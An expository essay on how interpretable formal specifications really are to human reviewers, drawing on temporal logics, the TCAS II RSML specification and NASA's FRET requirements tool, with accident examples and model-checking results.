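# What industrial experience with formal specification languages teaches about interpretable AI claims

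## What formal specifications are and what it means for a person to check one

A formal specification states what a system must or may do, using a language that, unlike English, has an exact mathematical meaning. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) explains that a formal language has a defined syntax, which determines which statements are well formed, and a defined semantics, which determines exactly when a system's behaviour satisfies a statement. Engineers have written formal specifications for airliner collision avoidance, railway signalling and cloud computing services, partly so that computers could check designs against them.

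Researchers in robotics and machine learning have since used these languages to write policies, which are rules that map what a system observes to what it does. A policy learned from data or by trial and error is usually a neural network with too many numbers for anyone to read. A logical formula is short, and each of its symbols has a fixed meaning. Many researchers therefore call policies and decision rules in formal logic interpretable, meaning that a person can read the formula and judge whether the behaviour is acceptable. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one such logic as "an interpretable formal language" with "human-readable logical formulas". *Interpretable Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that a formula reads much like ordinary English, so people can easily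 tell what goal a policy was trained towards.

Papers that make this claim seldom spell out their argument. Siu, Leahy and Mann reconstruct it in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023): most numbers in a formula have a meaning attached, unlike the weights in a neural network, and the formulas are usually small enough to print. They also looked for evidence in 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called temporal logic interpretable, and found that none had asked anyone but its own authors to interpret a formula. Siu told MIT News (2023) that researchers confuse precise semantics with interpretability to humans. Precise semantics are a property of the language alone, but interpretability also depends on who is reading and what that person has to decide.

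### Traces, state machines and model checkers

A trace is the sequence of states a system goes through in one run, whether recorded or only possible. A state machine describes the system that produces the traces as a set of states and the conditions for moving between them. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both with a robot in an office building. Each state records which room the robot is in and whether the conference room is busy. In one possible trace, the robot leaves the storage room, goes back and forth between two offices, and at some point visits the break room.

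Temporal logics are languages for describing traces. Linear temporal logic (LTL) starts from facts that are true or false in each state and joins them with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "implies" (⇒). It adds operators for time: "next" (X), "eventually" (F, for "finally"), "always" (G, for "globally") and "until" (U). Many authors draw F as a diamond and G as a square. With words for the rooms, the specification for the office robot is:

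GF office1 ∧ GF office2 ∧ G(busy ⇒ ¬conference) ∧ F breakroom

"GF office1" means that at every moment a visit to the first office is still to come, so the robot keeps returning for ever. The clause with "busy" requires the robot to stay out of the conference room whenever someone is using it, and the last clause requires at least one visit to the break room. The conference-room clause needs its brackets because G usually binds more tightly than ⇒. Without them, the clause would mean only that if the room is busy for ever, the robot is not in it at the start.

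A model checker is a program that searches the reachable states of a model for violations of a property like this one. If there are none, the property holds for every run of the model. Otherwise, the model checker produces a counterexample, a concrete trace that shows how the property fails. A person can follow a counterexample step by step without knowing any logic. Falsification tools also search for counterexamples, but not exhaustively, so failing to find one does not prove that the property holds.

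### Signal temporal logic

Robots and vehicles have speeds and distances, which true-or-false facts capture poorly. Signal temporal logic (STL) uses comparisons instead, such as "gap ≥ 6", an example from *Synchronous Observers Revisited for Runtime Verification of Lustre Using STL* (2026). It also attaches a time window, from a to b, to each operator. For a formula evaluated at time t, the operators mean:

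- G[a,b] φ: φ holds at every moment from t+a to t+b.
- F[a,b] φ: φ holds at one moment or more between t+a and t+b.
- φ U[a,b] ψ: ψ holds at some moment between t+a and t+b, and φ holds at every moment from t until then.

Time windows are measured from the moment of evaluation, not from a fixed clock. This matters when one operator is nested inside another. The definition of U follows *Synchronous Signal Temporal Logic for Decidable Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) and requires φ to hold from t itself, even if the window opens later. This definition is easy to get backwards. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) print it with the two sides exchanged in the appendix to *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, a study of how well people understand STL, though their experiment did not use U.

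Suppose that "gap" is the distance in metres from a self-driving car to the car in front, and that time runs in seconds. Here is a short formula about it:

G[0,60] F[0,3] (gap ≥ 6)

The formula G[0,60] F[0,3] (gap ≥ 6) means that at every moment of the next sixty seconds, the gap will be at least six metres at some point within the following three seconds. An engineer might write this so that the car quickly regains its distance after another driver cuts in. Swapping the two operators gives F[0,3] G[0,60] (gap ≥ 6), which is much stricter. It requires a full minute, starting within three seconds, in which the gap never falls below six metres.

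STL also assigns each trace a number, its robustness, for how comfortably it satisfies a formula. For "gap ≥ 6" the number is the gap minus 6. G takes the smallest value over its window and F takes the largest. For the first formula that gives:

robustness = min over t in [0,60] of ( max over s in [0,3] of ( gap(t+s) − 6 ) )

A positive robustness value means that the trace satisfies the formula, and a negative value means that it does not. If the gap reaches eight metres at some point in every three-second window, the robustness is at least 2, even if the gap falls to zero between those points. A car could therefore hit the one in front and still satisfy the formula by an apparently safe margin, provided the gap returned to eight metres quickly enough.

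### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that a system or design satisfies its specification, while validation means checking that the specification captures what people want. The car that bounces back would pass verification, and only validation could catch the problem.

*What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004), a draft textbook chapter, splits verification and validation into two questions each. In verification, engineers ask whether the program satisfies its specification, and whether the specification, given the stated facts about the world, is enough to meet the stated requirements. In validation, they ask whether they have found all the relevant requirements and all the relevant facts. If engineers write all these statements precisely enough, verification is objective and a machine could in principle do it. Validation remains a matter of judgement, because people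 can disagree about what is true of the world or what they need.

A system can satisfy its specification and still do harm, as an example in *From Worlds to Machines*, by the software engineer Axel van Lamsweerde, shows. A car has an automatic handbrake that should release when the driver wants to set off. The controller cannot sense what the driver wants, but it can sense engine speed, so its specification is to release the brake when engine speed rises. This works if engine speed rises only when the driver presses the accelerator, and if she presses it only when she wants to set off. On a hot day the air conditioner starts, engine speed rises and the brake releases. The controller has met its specification. A proof that the specification meets the requirement would also have been valid, but it would have relied on the false assumption that engine speed rises only when the driver presses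 the accelerator.

Easterbrook gives a similar example from aviation. The requirement is that reverse thrust, which slows an aircraft after landing, should be available only while the aircraft is moving on the runway. Software cannot observe that directly, so the specification makes reverse thrust available if and only if the wheels are turning. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 touched down very lightly on a wet runway in Warsaw. Its braking systems engaged late, and it ran off the end of the runway and caught fire. Two people died. The wheel rule simplifies what happened. *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report* says that the left landing gear leg did not compress enough for the computer to register a landing, which delayed the thrust reversers and the spoilers (wing panels that help brake the aircraft) by about nine seconds. Other factors also contributed. But in both versions,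 the software used a measurable condition to stand in for "the aircraft has landed", and that condition was not met until some time after the aircraft had touched down.

Nancy Leveson, a software safety specialist quoted by Hurley and colleagues, holds that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements rather than mistakes in implementing them. If she is right, a proof of correctness won't catch the most dangerous errors. Someone has to notice them, so it matters a great deal whether people can understand specifications.

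### Four tasks for a reader

"Reading a specification" can mean four different tasks, each harder than the one before.

The easiest task in checking a formal specification is knowing what the symbols mean, for example that G means "always" and that the numbers beside it are a time window. A page of definitions is enough to get started, and software can remove the task by printing English words instead of symbols.

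The next task is to decide whether a single trace satisfies the formula. For the car, this means searching a 63-second record of the gap (the sixty-second window and up to three seconds after it) for any three-second stretch in which the gap stays below six metres. This is tedious but mechanical, and a program called a runtime monitor can do it.

Deciding whether every permitted trace is acceptable is much harder, because the reader has to think of traces that nobody has shown them. A few good traces don't show that a specification is acceptable, since a single bad one is enough to make it unacceptable. Manganaris and colleagues mention the instruction "always periodically return to the charging station", which a robot can satisfy by never leaving the charging station. Siu and colleagues tested people on this task by asking whether a robot that obeyed a given formula would always win a simple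 game, and the participants were right less than half the time. A model checker can help, but only if someone has first written down what "acceptable" means. For the car, a second property requiring the gap to stay above zero would expose the collision.

Noticing a missing requirement is the hardest task. In the game, readers knew what counted as success, but an engineer reviewing a real specification often has to supply that standard from their own knowledge, and nothing in the text points to what is missing. The office robot's specification contains no rule against running into people, and a reader could understand every symbol without noticing the omission. Easterbrook warns that any specification will usually miss some requirements. Finding them takes knowledge of the subject, such as air conditioners or wet runways, more than knowledge of logic. A domain expert, such as a pilot or signalling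 engineer, may therefore do this better than a logician, provided the expert can read the notation.

### Specifications that prescribe and specifications that describe

A specification can be a rule that a system must obey or a description of what the system already does. Van Lamsweerde credits the software engineer Michael Jackson with making this distinction central to the study of requirements. A University of Washington lecture slide, *Optative vs. indicative moods*, illustrates it with Jackson's example of a logical formula meaning that everyone on the escalator is wearing shoes. A barefoot passenger proves the formula false if it is a description, but violates it if it is a rule. The formula is identical in both cases, so a reader has to learn from somewhere else which kind it is.

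In industry, engineers usually write the specification as a rule the system must follow, then build or check the system against it. Research on learned policies often starts from behaviour instead. In specification mining, a program infers a formula from example traces. The formula then describes the policy, and the description can be wrong. Its faithfulness, meaning how closely it matches what the policy does, is a separate question from whether the described behaviour is acceptable. Someone could understand a mined formula perfectly and approve the behaviour it describes, even though the system behaves differently.

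The method of Liu and colleagues combines the two kinds. One neural network infers an STL formula that separates an expert's demonstrations from other behaviour, so the formula starts as a description of the expert. A second network, the policy, then trains to maximize the formula's robustness, which makes the formula a target. The two steps alternate, and the policy's own attempts are added as examples of wrong behaviour so that the formula fits the expert increasingly closely. The final formula shows a reader what the policy was trained to satisfy, but it does not show that the policy, which is still a neural network, satisfies it. The formulas of Wang and colleagues sort recorded trajectories into two classes and do not control anything. Researchers call all of these interpretable, although approving the formula means approving something different in each case.

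### What to ask of each case

When engineers report that people checked a specification, they could mean any of the four tasks, with any amount of help. To use such a report as evidence about interpretability, we need to know who read the specification, what they were judging, what tools they used, and which errors they found and missed.

It matters who the readers were, because someone who designed the notation and an airline pilot bring very different knowledge to a specification. It also matters what they judged, because being able to follow single traces is weak evidence that a reader can foresee all the traces the specification permits. Tools can change the task. If a model checker produced counterexamples and engineers judged those, the engineers were reading traces, and we learn little about whether they could read the formula. Errors found are the best sign that readers understood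 the specification, since people can also approve a document they have not understood. Errors missed are the hardest to learn about. They tend to surface only when another team repeats the analysis or something goes wrong in service, and the people who write up a project are often the ones who did the checking.

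## The TCAS II aircraft collision avoidance specification

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System II (TCAS II) is a computer on board airliners that warns pilots about nearby aircraft and, when a collision looks possible, advises them to climb or descend. It works independently of air traffic control. Engineers wrote its rules by hand, whereas a computer calculated the rules of its successor, ACAS X. In the early 1990s a university group wrote a formal specification of the TCAS II rules, and pilots and aviation engineers, many of whom knew little about software, reviewed it.

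When another aircraft becomes a threat, TCAS II predicts the vertical separation between the two at their closest point, both if its own pilot climbs and if its own pilot descends. It picks the direction that gives more separation, and then the gentlest manoeuvre in that direction that is still safe. The resulting instruction, called a resolution advisory, might be to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. If the other aircraft moves the wrong way, TCAS II can raise the rate to 2,500 feet per minute or reverse the direction.

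### From pseudocode to a state machine

From 1983, the highest-level description of TCAS II was a performance standard written partly in English and partly in pseudocode, a simplified programming language meant for human readers. *Requirements Specification for Process-Control Systems* (Leveson, Heimdahl and colleagues, 1992) describes the pseudocode, which ran to about 300 pages, as hard to read. It had no local variables, and years of corrections had made it more complicated than the rules required. It also did not record the reasons for the rules, so in some places nobody could tell a requirement from an accident of programming.

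The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) found it difficult to certify equipment without proper requirements. In 1990 a committee from industry and government began writing some in ordinary English, while Nancy Leveson's group at the University of California, Irvine, started a formal specification as a research experiment. The committee later abandoned its English draft and adopted the formal specification as the official one, which is a good sign that its members could use it. The specification is about 400 pages long, according to *TCAS specification*, a slide from a talk on a later study of the document.

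Leveson's group had not planned to invent a language. Leveson (1998), in *Designing a Requirements Specification Language for Reactive Systems*, recalls that the standard languages proved inadequate when the group had to describe everything a real system did, rather than only the parts that suited the notation. The closest fit was Statecharts, a graphical notation for state machines. The group changed it so much in response to reviewers that they renamed it the Requirements State Machine Language (RSML).

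RSML takes from Statecharts a way to keep diagrams small. An ordinary state machine needs a separate state for every combination of its components' states, so if one component has four states and another has seven, it needs 28. Statecharts and RSML let the two components sit side by side, so the diagram shows only eleven. One component of the TCAS II specification, for example, records whether another aircraft is a threat, a potential threat, "proximate traffic" or "other traffic". Leveson and colleagues estimated that TCAS II had at least 10⁴⁰ states, but their diagrams showed about a hundred, on five pages.

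The group first built a simple model of TCAS II, then had to complicate it to match errors and poor decisions in the pseudocode, because regulators had used that pseudocode to certify the equipment already flying. The specification therefore began as a description of an existing system and became a rule for future systems when the committee adopted it.

### Three ways to write a condition

Each arrow in an RSML diagram carries a condition for moving from one state to the next. The group first wrote these conditions in predicate calculus, the standard notation of mathematical logic. If we replace each comparison with a letter, one of their conditions has this form:

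A ∧ (B ∨ (C ∧ D)) ∧ ((E ∧ F) ∨ (G ∧ ((H ∧ I) ∨ (¬H ∧ J))))

The letter G, for instance, stands for "the current vertical separation is more than 150 feet". The outside reviewers found the notation unnatural and impossible to review, and told the group to come up with something else. The group had thought it perfectly clear, but discovered that they also had trouble with the longer formulas. While working on a replacement, they found logical errors in their first draft that had not been at all obvious before.

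In its second attempt, the group replaced the logical phrases with English ones and listed the logic each one stood for. This looked friendlier but helped little, because unfamiliar symbols had been only a small part of the difficulty. Readers no longer had to decode the comparisons, but they still had to work out which "or" belonged inside which "and".

The third notation was the AND/OR table. Here is the table for the formula (E1 ∧ ¬E2) ∨ (E1 ∧ E3):

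| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | T | T |
| E2 | F | · |
| E3 | · | T |

A column is true if every T and F in it matches the facts, and the table is true if at least one column is. A dot means "don't care", so that row's value does not affect the column. If E1 is true and the other two are false, column 1 matches and the condition holds. If E1 and E2 are true and E3 is false, column 1 fails on its second row and column 2 fails on its third, so the condition does not hold. The table is true for three of the eight possible combinations of values. A reader can work this out by checking one column at a time, without matching brackets.

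The dots turned out to be useful in themselves, because a reviewer who reaches the dot for E3 in the table has to consider whether E3 really makes no difference there. The first half of the formula leaves out E3, so a reader has no particular reason to think about it.

The rule for when another aircraft counts as a potential threat shows how this might work in practice. As Leveson and colleagues summarise it in English, the other aircraft must pass a test of its range. If it is reporting its altitude and is airborne, it must pass an altitude test too. If it is not reporting its altitude, the TCAS II aircraft must itself be below 15,500 feet. One table that fits this summary is:

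| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the range test | T | T |
| Reports its altitude | T | F |
| Is airborne | T | · |
| Passes the altitude test | T | · |
| Own aircraft is below 15,500 feet | · | T |

The English summary leaves unclear whether an aircraft that reports its altitude but is on the ground is a potential threat. In this table, such an aircraft matches neither column, so it is not a potential threat. A pilot who has never studied logic can also look at the dot beside "is airborne" and decide whether an aircraft that is on the ground and reports no altitude should count as a potential threat.

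AND/OR tables can become large because they multiply out every bracket. The long formula above has two ways to satisfy its first bracket and three ways to satisfy its second, so its table needs six columns and ten rows. A condition made of n brackets with two alternatives each needs 2ⁿ columns, so five brackets need 32. The group kept tables small with macros, which are named tables that other tables can refer to. Most macros matched concepts that aviation experts already used, such as "potential threat", so the experts understood the names. But readers have to turn to another page to look up each macro, so the group tried not to use too many.

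### What the reviewers found

People from the FAA, aircraft and equipment manufacturers, airlines and pilots' groups read the drafts. According to Leveson and colleagues, these readers were quickly finding errors in the group's first version after only a ten-minute tutorial on the notation. The "don't care" cells in the tables also led them to notice omissions. Some engineers said they liked the tables' resemblance to the logic tables they already used at work.

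The experts found real errors after only ten minutes of training. But the errors that Leveson and colleagues describe here are ones the academics made in writing down TCAS II. The experts already knew how TCAS II worked, so they only had to understand the tables to spot these errors. Finding a flaw in TCAS II itself is harder, because the reader's existing idea of the system may contain the same mistake.

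The group later added an English description beneath the table for each transition. Reviewers of later drafts could have read the English and used the table to settle doubtful points, or ignored the table. The reports of successful review do not show which of these happened.

An independent team verified the specification by comparing it with the pseudocode. They reported a large number of discrepancies, many of which led to no change because they reflected quirks of the pseudocode rather than requirements. The team did not validate the requirements themselves, so a dangerous rule that appeared in both documents would have passed.

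All of these reports come from the language's designers, and none of them gives figures for how many errors reviewers found, how serious the errors were or how many reviewers found each one. Nobody counted the errors that reviewers missed. In their 1992 paper, the designers hypothesized that a model closer to the reviewer's own thinking helps people find errors, but said this still needed experiments. Leveson wrote in 1998 that the group was "only half-satisfied" with the language. In 2002, researchers ran one of the experiments, testing how well people read different specification notations.

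The tables also help less with the hardest kind of review, noticing that a requirement is missing. A dot appears only where a row meets a column, so if nobody included a row for some condition, there is no cell to prompt a reviewer to ask about it. *Completeness in Formal Specification Language Design for Process-Control Systems* (Leveson, 2000) cites psychological experiments in which people solving a problem with an incomplete diagram did worse than people with no diagram. Both experts and novices treated the diagram as complete and overlooked factors that the experimenters had deliberately left out.

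Leveson's group tried to prevent missing requirements by listing what every control system's specification should cover. The list grew from 26 criteria in the 1980s to about 60. One criterion is that the software must have a defined response if an expected input doesn't arrive within a given time. Engineers told the group that the criteria were very useful for finding flaws but hard to apply as a checklist, so the group tried to build as many as possible into the specification language itself. Leveson also notes that no experiment had confirmed the frequent suggestion that using a formal language is enough to expose gaps.

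### Keeping the specification close to what experts know

The group spent much of its effort deciding what to leave out of the specification. Its main rule was to describe TCAS II as a black box, using only the inputs, the outputs and the relationship between them. A pilot cares when TCAS II tells her to climb, but not which variable stores that instruction. The group found this rule hard to follow and kept slipping into describing how to compute an answer, even when not looking at the pseudocode.

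They justified the rule by semantic distance, which Zimmerman, Rodriguez and colleagues, in *Making Formal Methods Practical*, loosely define as the effort needed to translate from one model to another. A reviewer compares the specification with her mental picture of the system, and the more translation this takes, the more likely she is to miss a mismatch. RSML therefore describes TCAS II through the states of the aircraft around it, which pilots and engineers already think about. This makes more work for programmers, because a black-box description is further from a finished program than the pseudocode was. The group accepted the extra work because they thought mistakes in requirements were the hardest to find.

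Another of their rules, which they called information exposure, is to show as much relevant context as possible next to whatever a reader is looking at. Programmers usually do the opposite and hide detail, so that a reader meets a large system in manageable pieces. The group's early drafts hid as much as possible at every level, but conditions at one level often referred to states hidden at another, which made those conditions very hard to understand. Most of the final specification has only two levels, an overview and one diagram for each major component.

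The TCAS II team put the reader first when a choice made the document easier to read but harder to write. The text gives a distance of 300 feet as "300 feet", with a small label naming the constant, so readers don't have to look up the number in an appendix. Every name comes with the page number of its definition. The main diagrams fold out so readers can keep them in view while studying a table elsewhere. The specification is still formal because each table and diagram has one exact translation into mathematics, which software can analyse and reviewers never need to see.

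The group could not have found most of this out alone, because they had usually pictured themselves as the readers. Leveson and colleagues say familiarity with mathematical notation had hidden its weaknesses from the group.

### Internal events and the move to SpecTRM-RL

The events that coordinate the parts of an RSML machine kept causing trouble. An event is a signal that one part broadcasts to all the others. Some events come from outside, such as a message from a sensor. Others are internal and exist only to put calculations in the right order. For instance, TCAS II has to work out its own altitude layer before it can classify another aircraft.

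In a simplified version of an example from the 1992 paper, a signal x arrives, and one component reacts by changing state and broadcasting a second signal, y. Another component has two exits from its current state, one triggered by x and the other by y. Under the definition of Statecharts that the group examined, it could take either exit, because x and y count as happening in the same instant. The group thought this would mislead reviewers, so they changed the rule to make all reactions to x come first. The second component then always takes the exit triggered by x.

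This made the result predictable, but readers still had to follow chains of signals across the document to predict it. The new rule also allowed a chain to continue forever if two signals kept triggering each other. By 1992 the group admitted that the overall order of events was hard to understand from the specification, and they had added a list of events to help.

In *SpecTRM*, Leveson, Reese and Heimdahl later reported that reviewers had found internal events hard to understand, and that different readers had interpreted the same specified behaviour differently. In a way this is worse than confusing them, because two reviewers could both approve a page while imagining different systems. RSML had an exact definition, so at most one of them was right, but the definition could not help a reader who had misread the page without realising it. Siu's group later described this gap between precise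 semantics and interpretability.

The designers call internal events error-prone but do not say how many mistakes these events caused. They dropped internal events from their next language, SpecTRM-RL, the requirements language of the SpecTRM toolset, arguing that a description limited to how outputs depend on inputs does not need them.

SpecTRM-RL kept the AND/OR tables and split each one into two parts, one for the controller's operating modes and one for the state of whatever it controls. Zimmerman and colleagues, aerospace engineering students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used the language to specify a flight control system like that of the MD-11 airliner, with Leveson as reviewer. They found that the split helped them notice omissions. None of the students had built a formal specification before. They trained by reading a paper and one small example, and finished the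 model in about eight person-months.

Their report describes where readers had trouble understanding the model, which makes it more useful than the TCAS II papers on that point. The students could understand the model in reasonable chunks, but found it "a challenging, if not impossible, task" to keep an accurate picture of the whole system in mind. They often found it very hard to tell what a proposed change would affect. They thought a large English specification would have been even worse.

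Dulac, Viguier and colleagues, in *On the Use of Visualization in Formal Requirements Specification*, ran into the same limit when two new students inherited a specification of more than 500 pages for the MD-11's flight management system. They concluded that even a notation designed for readability overwhelms the reader when the behaviour is complex enough. Redrawing the same information to suit a particular question helped them. For example, they turned six AND/OR tables into one decision tree and wrote an informal question above each step. The tree alone gave them little insight, but with the questions they could follow the reasoning, compare cases and spot omissions.

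### What automated analysis found

The simplest analysis of an RSML specification compares the conditions on all the transitions out of one state. The specification is consistent if no two conditions can be true at once, and complete if at least one is always true. Mats Heimdahl and Leveson built a tool that checks both properties, even when the conditions are on distant pages. In early versions of the TCAS II specification, they found places where identical conditions allowed the system either to raise or to lower its sensitivity level, which sets how much airspace around the aircraft it protects. A reviewer who reads one table at a time could easily miss such a conflict, because each table can look reasonable on its own.

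Chan, Anderson and colleagues (1998), in *Model Checking Large Software Specifications*, went further and translated part of the specification for a model checker. They modelled the logic for the aircraft carrying TCAS II in detail and that for other aircraft much more roughly. The model had about 10⁶⁵ possible states. Some of their main results were:

| Property | Result | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting transitions never occur together | Violated in early versions | Errors that Heimdahl and Leveson had already found |
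| The rules for the displayed climb rate never overlap | Violated | False alarm from the rough model of other aircraft |
| No advisory to descend below 1,000 feet | Holds | |
| No advisory to descend faster below 1,450 feet | Violated | Typing error in a condition |
| An advisory to climb comes with a target of at least 1,500 feet per minute upwards | Violated | Contradiction in the logic |

The last property concerns two things that the pilot sees together, the advisory and a target rate. In linear temporal logic it would look roughly like this:

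G(advisory = climb ⇒ target ≥ 1500)

The model checker produced a three-step counterexample. First, TCAS II advises the pilot to descend, with a target of at least 1,500 feet per minute. Next, it advises a faster descent, with a target of 2,500. Then the situation changes and the advisory reverses to "climb", but the rule for the target still gives a descent of at least 1,500 feet per minute, so the pilot would see an instruction to climb beside a descent target.

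As far as Chan and colleagues knew, nobody had noticed this contradiction before. The version they mainly studied dates from March 1993. Leveson's group had reported in November 1992 that the collision avoidance logic was complete and had been independently verified, so the contradiction had probably survived that check. Anyone who saw the three steps written out could tell that something was wrong, but it was hard to think of that sequence while reading a function on one page and a set of transitions on others.

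The typing error was a ">" where the specification needed "≤", which made the ban on faster descents near the ground last for only one step. The model checker found a violation, but according to a footnote, the researchers had already noticed the mistake while translating the specification by hand. They found it by reading, though translating a document symbol by symbol requires much closer reading than most reviews do.

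People also had to decide which properties to check. Chan and colleagues drew theirs from published documents and their own knowledge of TCAS II, and they note that the choice is often not obvious. They then had to examine the counterexamples to weed out false alarms. In their paper on SpecTRM, Leveson and her colleagues argue from industrial experience that human experts will find the most important errors, because no tool contains everything that experts know about flight rules, aircraft and pilots. That may well be true, but the TCAS II work cannot confirm it because nobody tallied the errors each method caught. Chan and colleagues also had access only to preliminary versions of the specification, and did not know whether the contradictory display remained in later ones.

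Errors that turned up in service would be a fairer test of the reviewers than the errors they found in the academics' first draft. Drumm (1996) describes a potential safety problem in the two versions of TCAS II that airlines flew in the early 1990s. It occurred most often in one kind of encounter between two aircraft that both carried TCAS II, and the FAA required a corrected version by the end of December 1994. Leveson's group had set out to match the logic in service, including its faults, so their tables probably contained the problem too. We would learn more about the tables by finding out whether any reviewer noticed it there.

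## Requirements in structured English for flight software

Most avionics companies kept writing requirements in English after RSML, usually as sentences built around the word "shall". Mavridou's *Formalizing and Analyzing Requirements with FRET* gives an example from an autopilot: "Exceeding sensor limits shall latch an autopilot pullup", provided that the pilot is not in control and nothing has failed. A pilot can read this without special training, but it doesn't specify how soon the pull-up must begin or what may end it.

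Structured English is meant to keep requirements readable while removing ambiguity. The designers of such a language choose a small set of sentence patterns and give each one an exact meaning in logic, so people can read the sentence while a model checker works on the formula. *A Compositional Proof Framework for FRETish Requirements* (Conrad, Titolo and colleagues, 2022) places these languages between ambiguous English and temporal logic. Readers seem to need even less training in them than the ten minutes the TCAS II reviewers spent on AND/OR tables. However, readers may give the words their everyday meaning, which may differ from the one the designers chose.

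### Translating "shall" statements by hand

An earlier project left the English unrestricted and translated it by hand. *Proving the Shalls*, by Miller, Tribble and colleagues, describes work by the avionics manufacturer Rockwell Collins, the University of Minnesota and NASA on a flight guidance system. Such a system compares an aircraft's position, speed and attitude with their desired values and calculates how the aircraft should pitch and roll. The team studied the mode logic, which determines which modes are active, such as the mode for following a selected heading. Their system never flew, but they designed it to be typical in size and complexity.

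The team first wrote the requirements as English "shall" statements. They then built a state-machine model of about 160 pages by hand, using a version of RSML without internal events, the most common source of errors in the TCAS II work according to Miller and colleagues. Finally, they translated each English statement into a logical property and used a model checker to check whether the model satisfied it.

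Most of the properties were in computation tree logic (CTL), a temporal logic in which AG means "in every reachable state" and AX means "in every possible next state". One requirement was that the guidance cues on the pilot's display, if they are off, shall appear when the autopilot is engaged. With words for the variables, the team's formula was:

AG((¬cues ∧ ¬autopilot) ⇒ AX(autopilot ⇒ cues))

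Under the formula, if the cues and the autopilot are both off and the autopilot comes on in the next state, the cues must come on too, but they may go off again a step later. "When the autopilot is engaged" can also mean "for as long as the autopilot is on", which would require the cues to stay on, so whoever translated the sentence had to choose between the two readings.

The team translated all 281 requirements into CTL, most in a few minutes each, and the model checker could verify the whole set in under an hour. Every requirement was either a condition on each reachable state or a condition linking a state to the next one. This regularity suggests that a small set of sentence patterns could cover a large part of a real specification.

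Miller and colleagues report "numerous errors" in both the English requirements and the model but do not count them. While building the model, they often went back and changed the English. Sometimes a statement was wrong, but more often the statements needed reorganising. Other errors appeared only when the model checker produced counterexamples.

One requirement was that pressing the heading switch shall select Heading Select mode if that mode is not already selected. The model checker found two exceptions. A more important event could occur at the same moment and override the switch, and the system ignored the switch while acting as the inactive backup. The team decided the model was right and added both exceptions to the English sentence, which they admit made it longer and harder to read.

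Engineers already understood the exception for the inactive backup, so the team thought that correction had little value. Simultaneous events mattered more, because some combinations put the model into unsafe states that simulation had not revealed. The team had to rank events by priority, using up to eleven levels.

A counterexample shows only that the model violates the property, so a person still has to decide which one to change. The proofs also cover only the CTL formulas, so if someone mistranslated an English sentence, the model checker could prove the wrong property and the English beside it would look verified.

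### How FRET turns a sentence into a formula

NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) does the translation automatically. As Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues, in *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET*, explain, users write in a restricted English called FRETISH. Each sentence has up to five fields and the word "shall", which follows the component. Here is an invented example, "in cruise mode when low_speed Autopilot shall immediately satisfy warning":

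| Field | What it states | Example | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The period in which the requirement applies | in cruise mode | No |
| Condition | What triggers it | when low_speed | No |
| Component | The part of the system that must obey | Autopilot | Yes |
| Timing | When the response must hold | immediately | No |
| Response | What must be true | satisfy warning | Yes |

The language is still growing. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026) applies FRET to a robot that helps people dress and describes an optional sixth field for probabilities.

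To translate a sentence, FRET identifies its kinds of scope, condition and timing, looks up the formula template for that combination, and fills in the user's variables. *The Ten Lockheed Martin Cyber-Physical Challenges* (Mavridou, Bourbouh et al., 2020) reports 112 templates, and FRET's developers have since added more.

FRET translates a sentence of the form "in M mode the software shall always satisfy R" into H(M ⇒ R). The operator H, for "historically", means "at every step up to now" and is the backward-looking counterpart of G. FRET also generates a forward-looking version.

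Other templates produce much less readable formulas. If the sentence also has a condition, as in "in M mode, if P, the software shall always satisfy R", the formula that Mavridou and colleagues print is more than ten lines long. FRET's users don't have to review the formula. The tool gives them a longer English description of the requirement's exact meaning, and a diagram that marks when the requirement applies and the points that trigger it. It also has a simulator, in which users set each variable to true or false at each step and see whether the requirement holds.

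### One requirement in three versions

Mavridou and colleagues show these aids at work on a requirement for an autopilot's "roll hold" mode, which keeps the aircraft at a chosen bank angle. In plain English, if the aircraft is banking at more than 30 degrees when roll hold engages, the autopilot shall set its reference angle to 30 degrees in the same direction. Let p mean that the bank exceeds 30 degrees, q that roll hold is engaged, and r that the reference is 30 degrees in the right direction. The team's first version was:

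if p & q Autopilot shall immediately satisfy r

Writing c for "p and q", FRET's template gives:

H((c ∧ (first ∨ Y¬c)) ⇒ r)

Y means "at the previous step", and "first" is true only at the first step of the run. The formula requires r to be true at each step where c becomes true, including the first step if c is true from the start. While c stays true, the autopilot may change the reference to any value.

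The team noticed this in the simulator. When they made c true for two steps in a row, FRET required r only at the first. They had wanted r whenever c was true, so they wrote a second version:

Autopilot shall always satisfy (p & q) ⇒ r

H((p ∧ q) ⇒ r)

In ordinary English, "if" can mean "at the moment when" or "whenever". In FRET it means "at the moment when", but the team had been thinking of "whenever".

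The second version still had a problem, because "engaged" might describe the moment when the mode starts or the whole time it is on. The team removed this doubt by making roll hold the scope of the requirement. With m for "in roll hold mode", the third version is:

when in roll hold mode Autopilot shall immediately satisfy p ⇒ r

H((m ∧ (first ∨ Y¬m)) ⇒ (p ⇒ r))

Now the bank angle matters only at the step when the aircraft enters the mode. Two invented traces show how much the versions differ, if we take q to be true for as long as roll hold is on:

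| Trace | First version | Second version | Third version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aircraft enters roll hold at a steady 40° bank. The reference is 30° for one step, then 40°. | Satisfied | Violated | Satisfied |
| The aircraft enters roll hold at 20°, with a reference of 20°. A gust then tips it to 35°, and the reference stays at 20°. | Violated | Violated | Satisfied |

The team included several of FRET's own developers and still needed three attempts. The simulator helped because they tried a trace that exposed the mistake. It could not have clarified what "engaged" meant, because FRET precisely defines words like "if" and "immediately" but treats variable names as labels. Any ambiguity in a name remains after translation.

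### FRET in industrial projects

The roll hold requirement comes from a set of ten problems that Lockheed Martin published to test formal tools. Each problem pairs English requirements with a design in Simulink, a widely used diagram-based modelling tool. Mavridou and colleagues formalised and analysed most of the requirements, using only seven of the 112 templates. They found ambiguous requirements, undefined parts of the designs and small bugs in the checking tools. Turning the English into FRETISH was not always straightforward.

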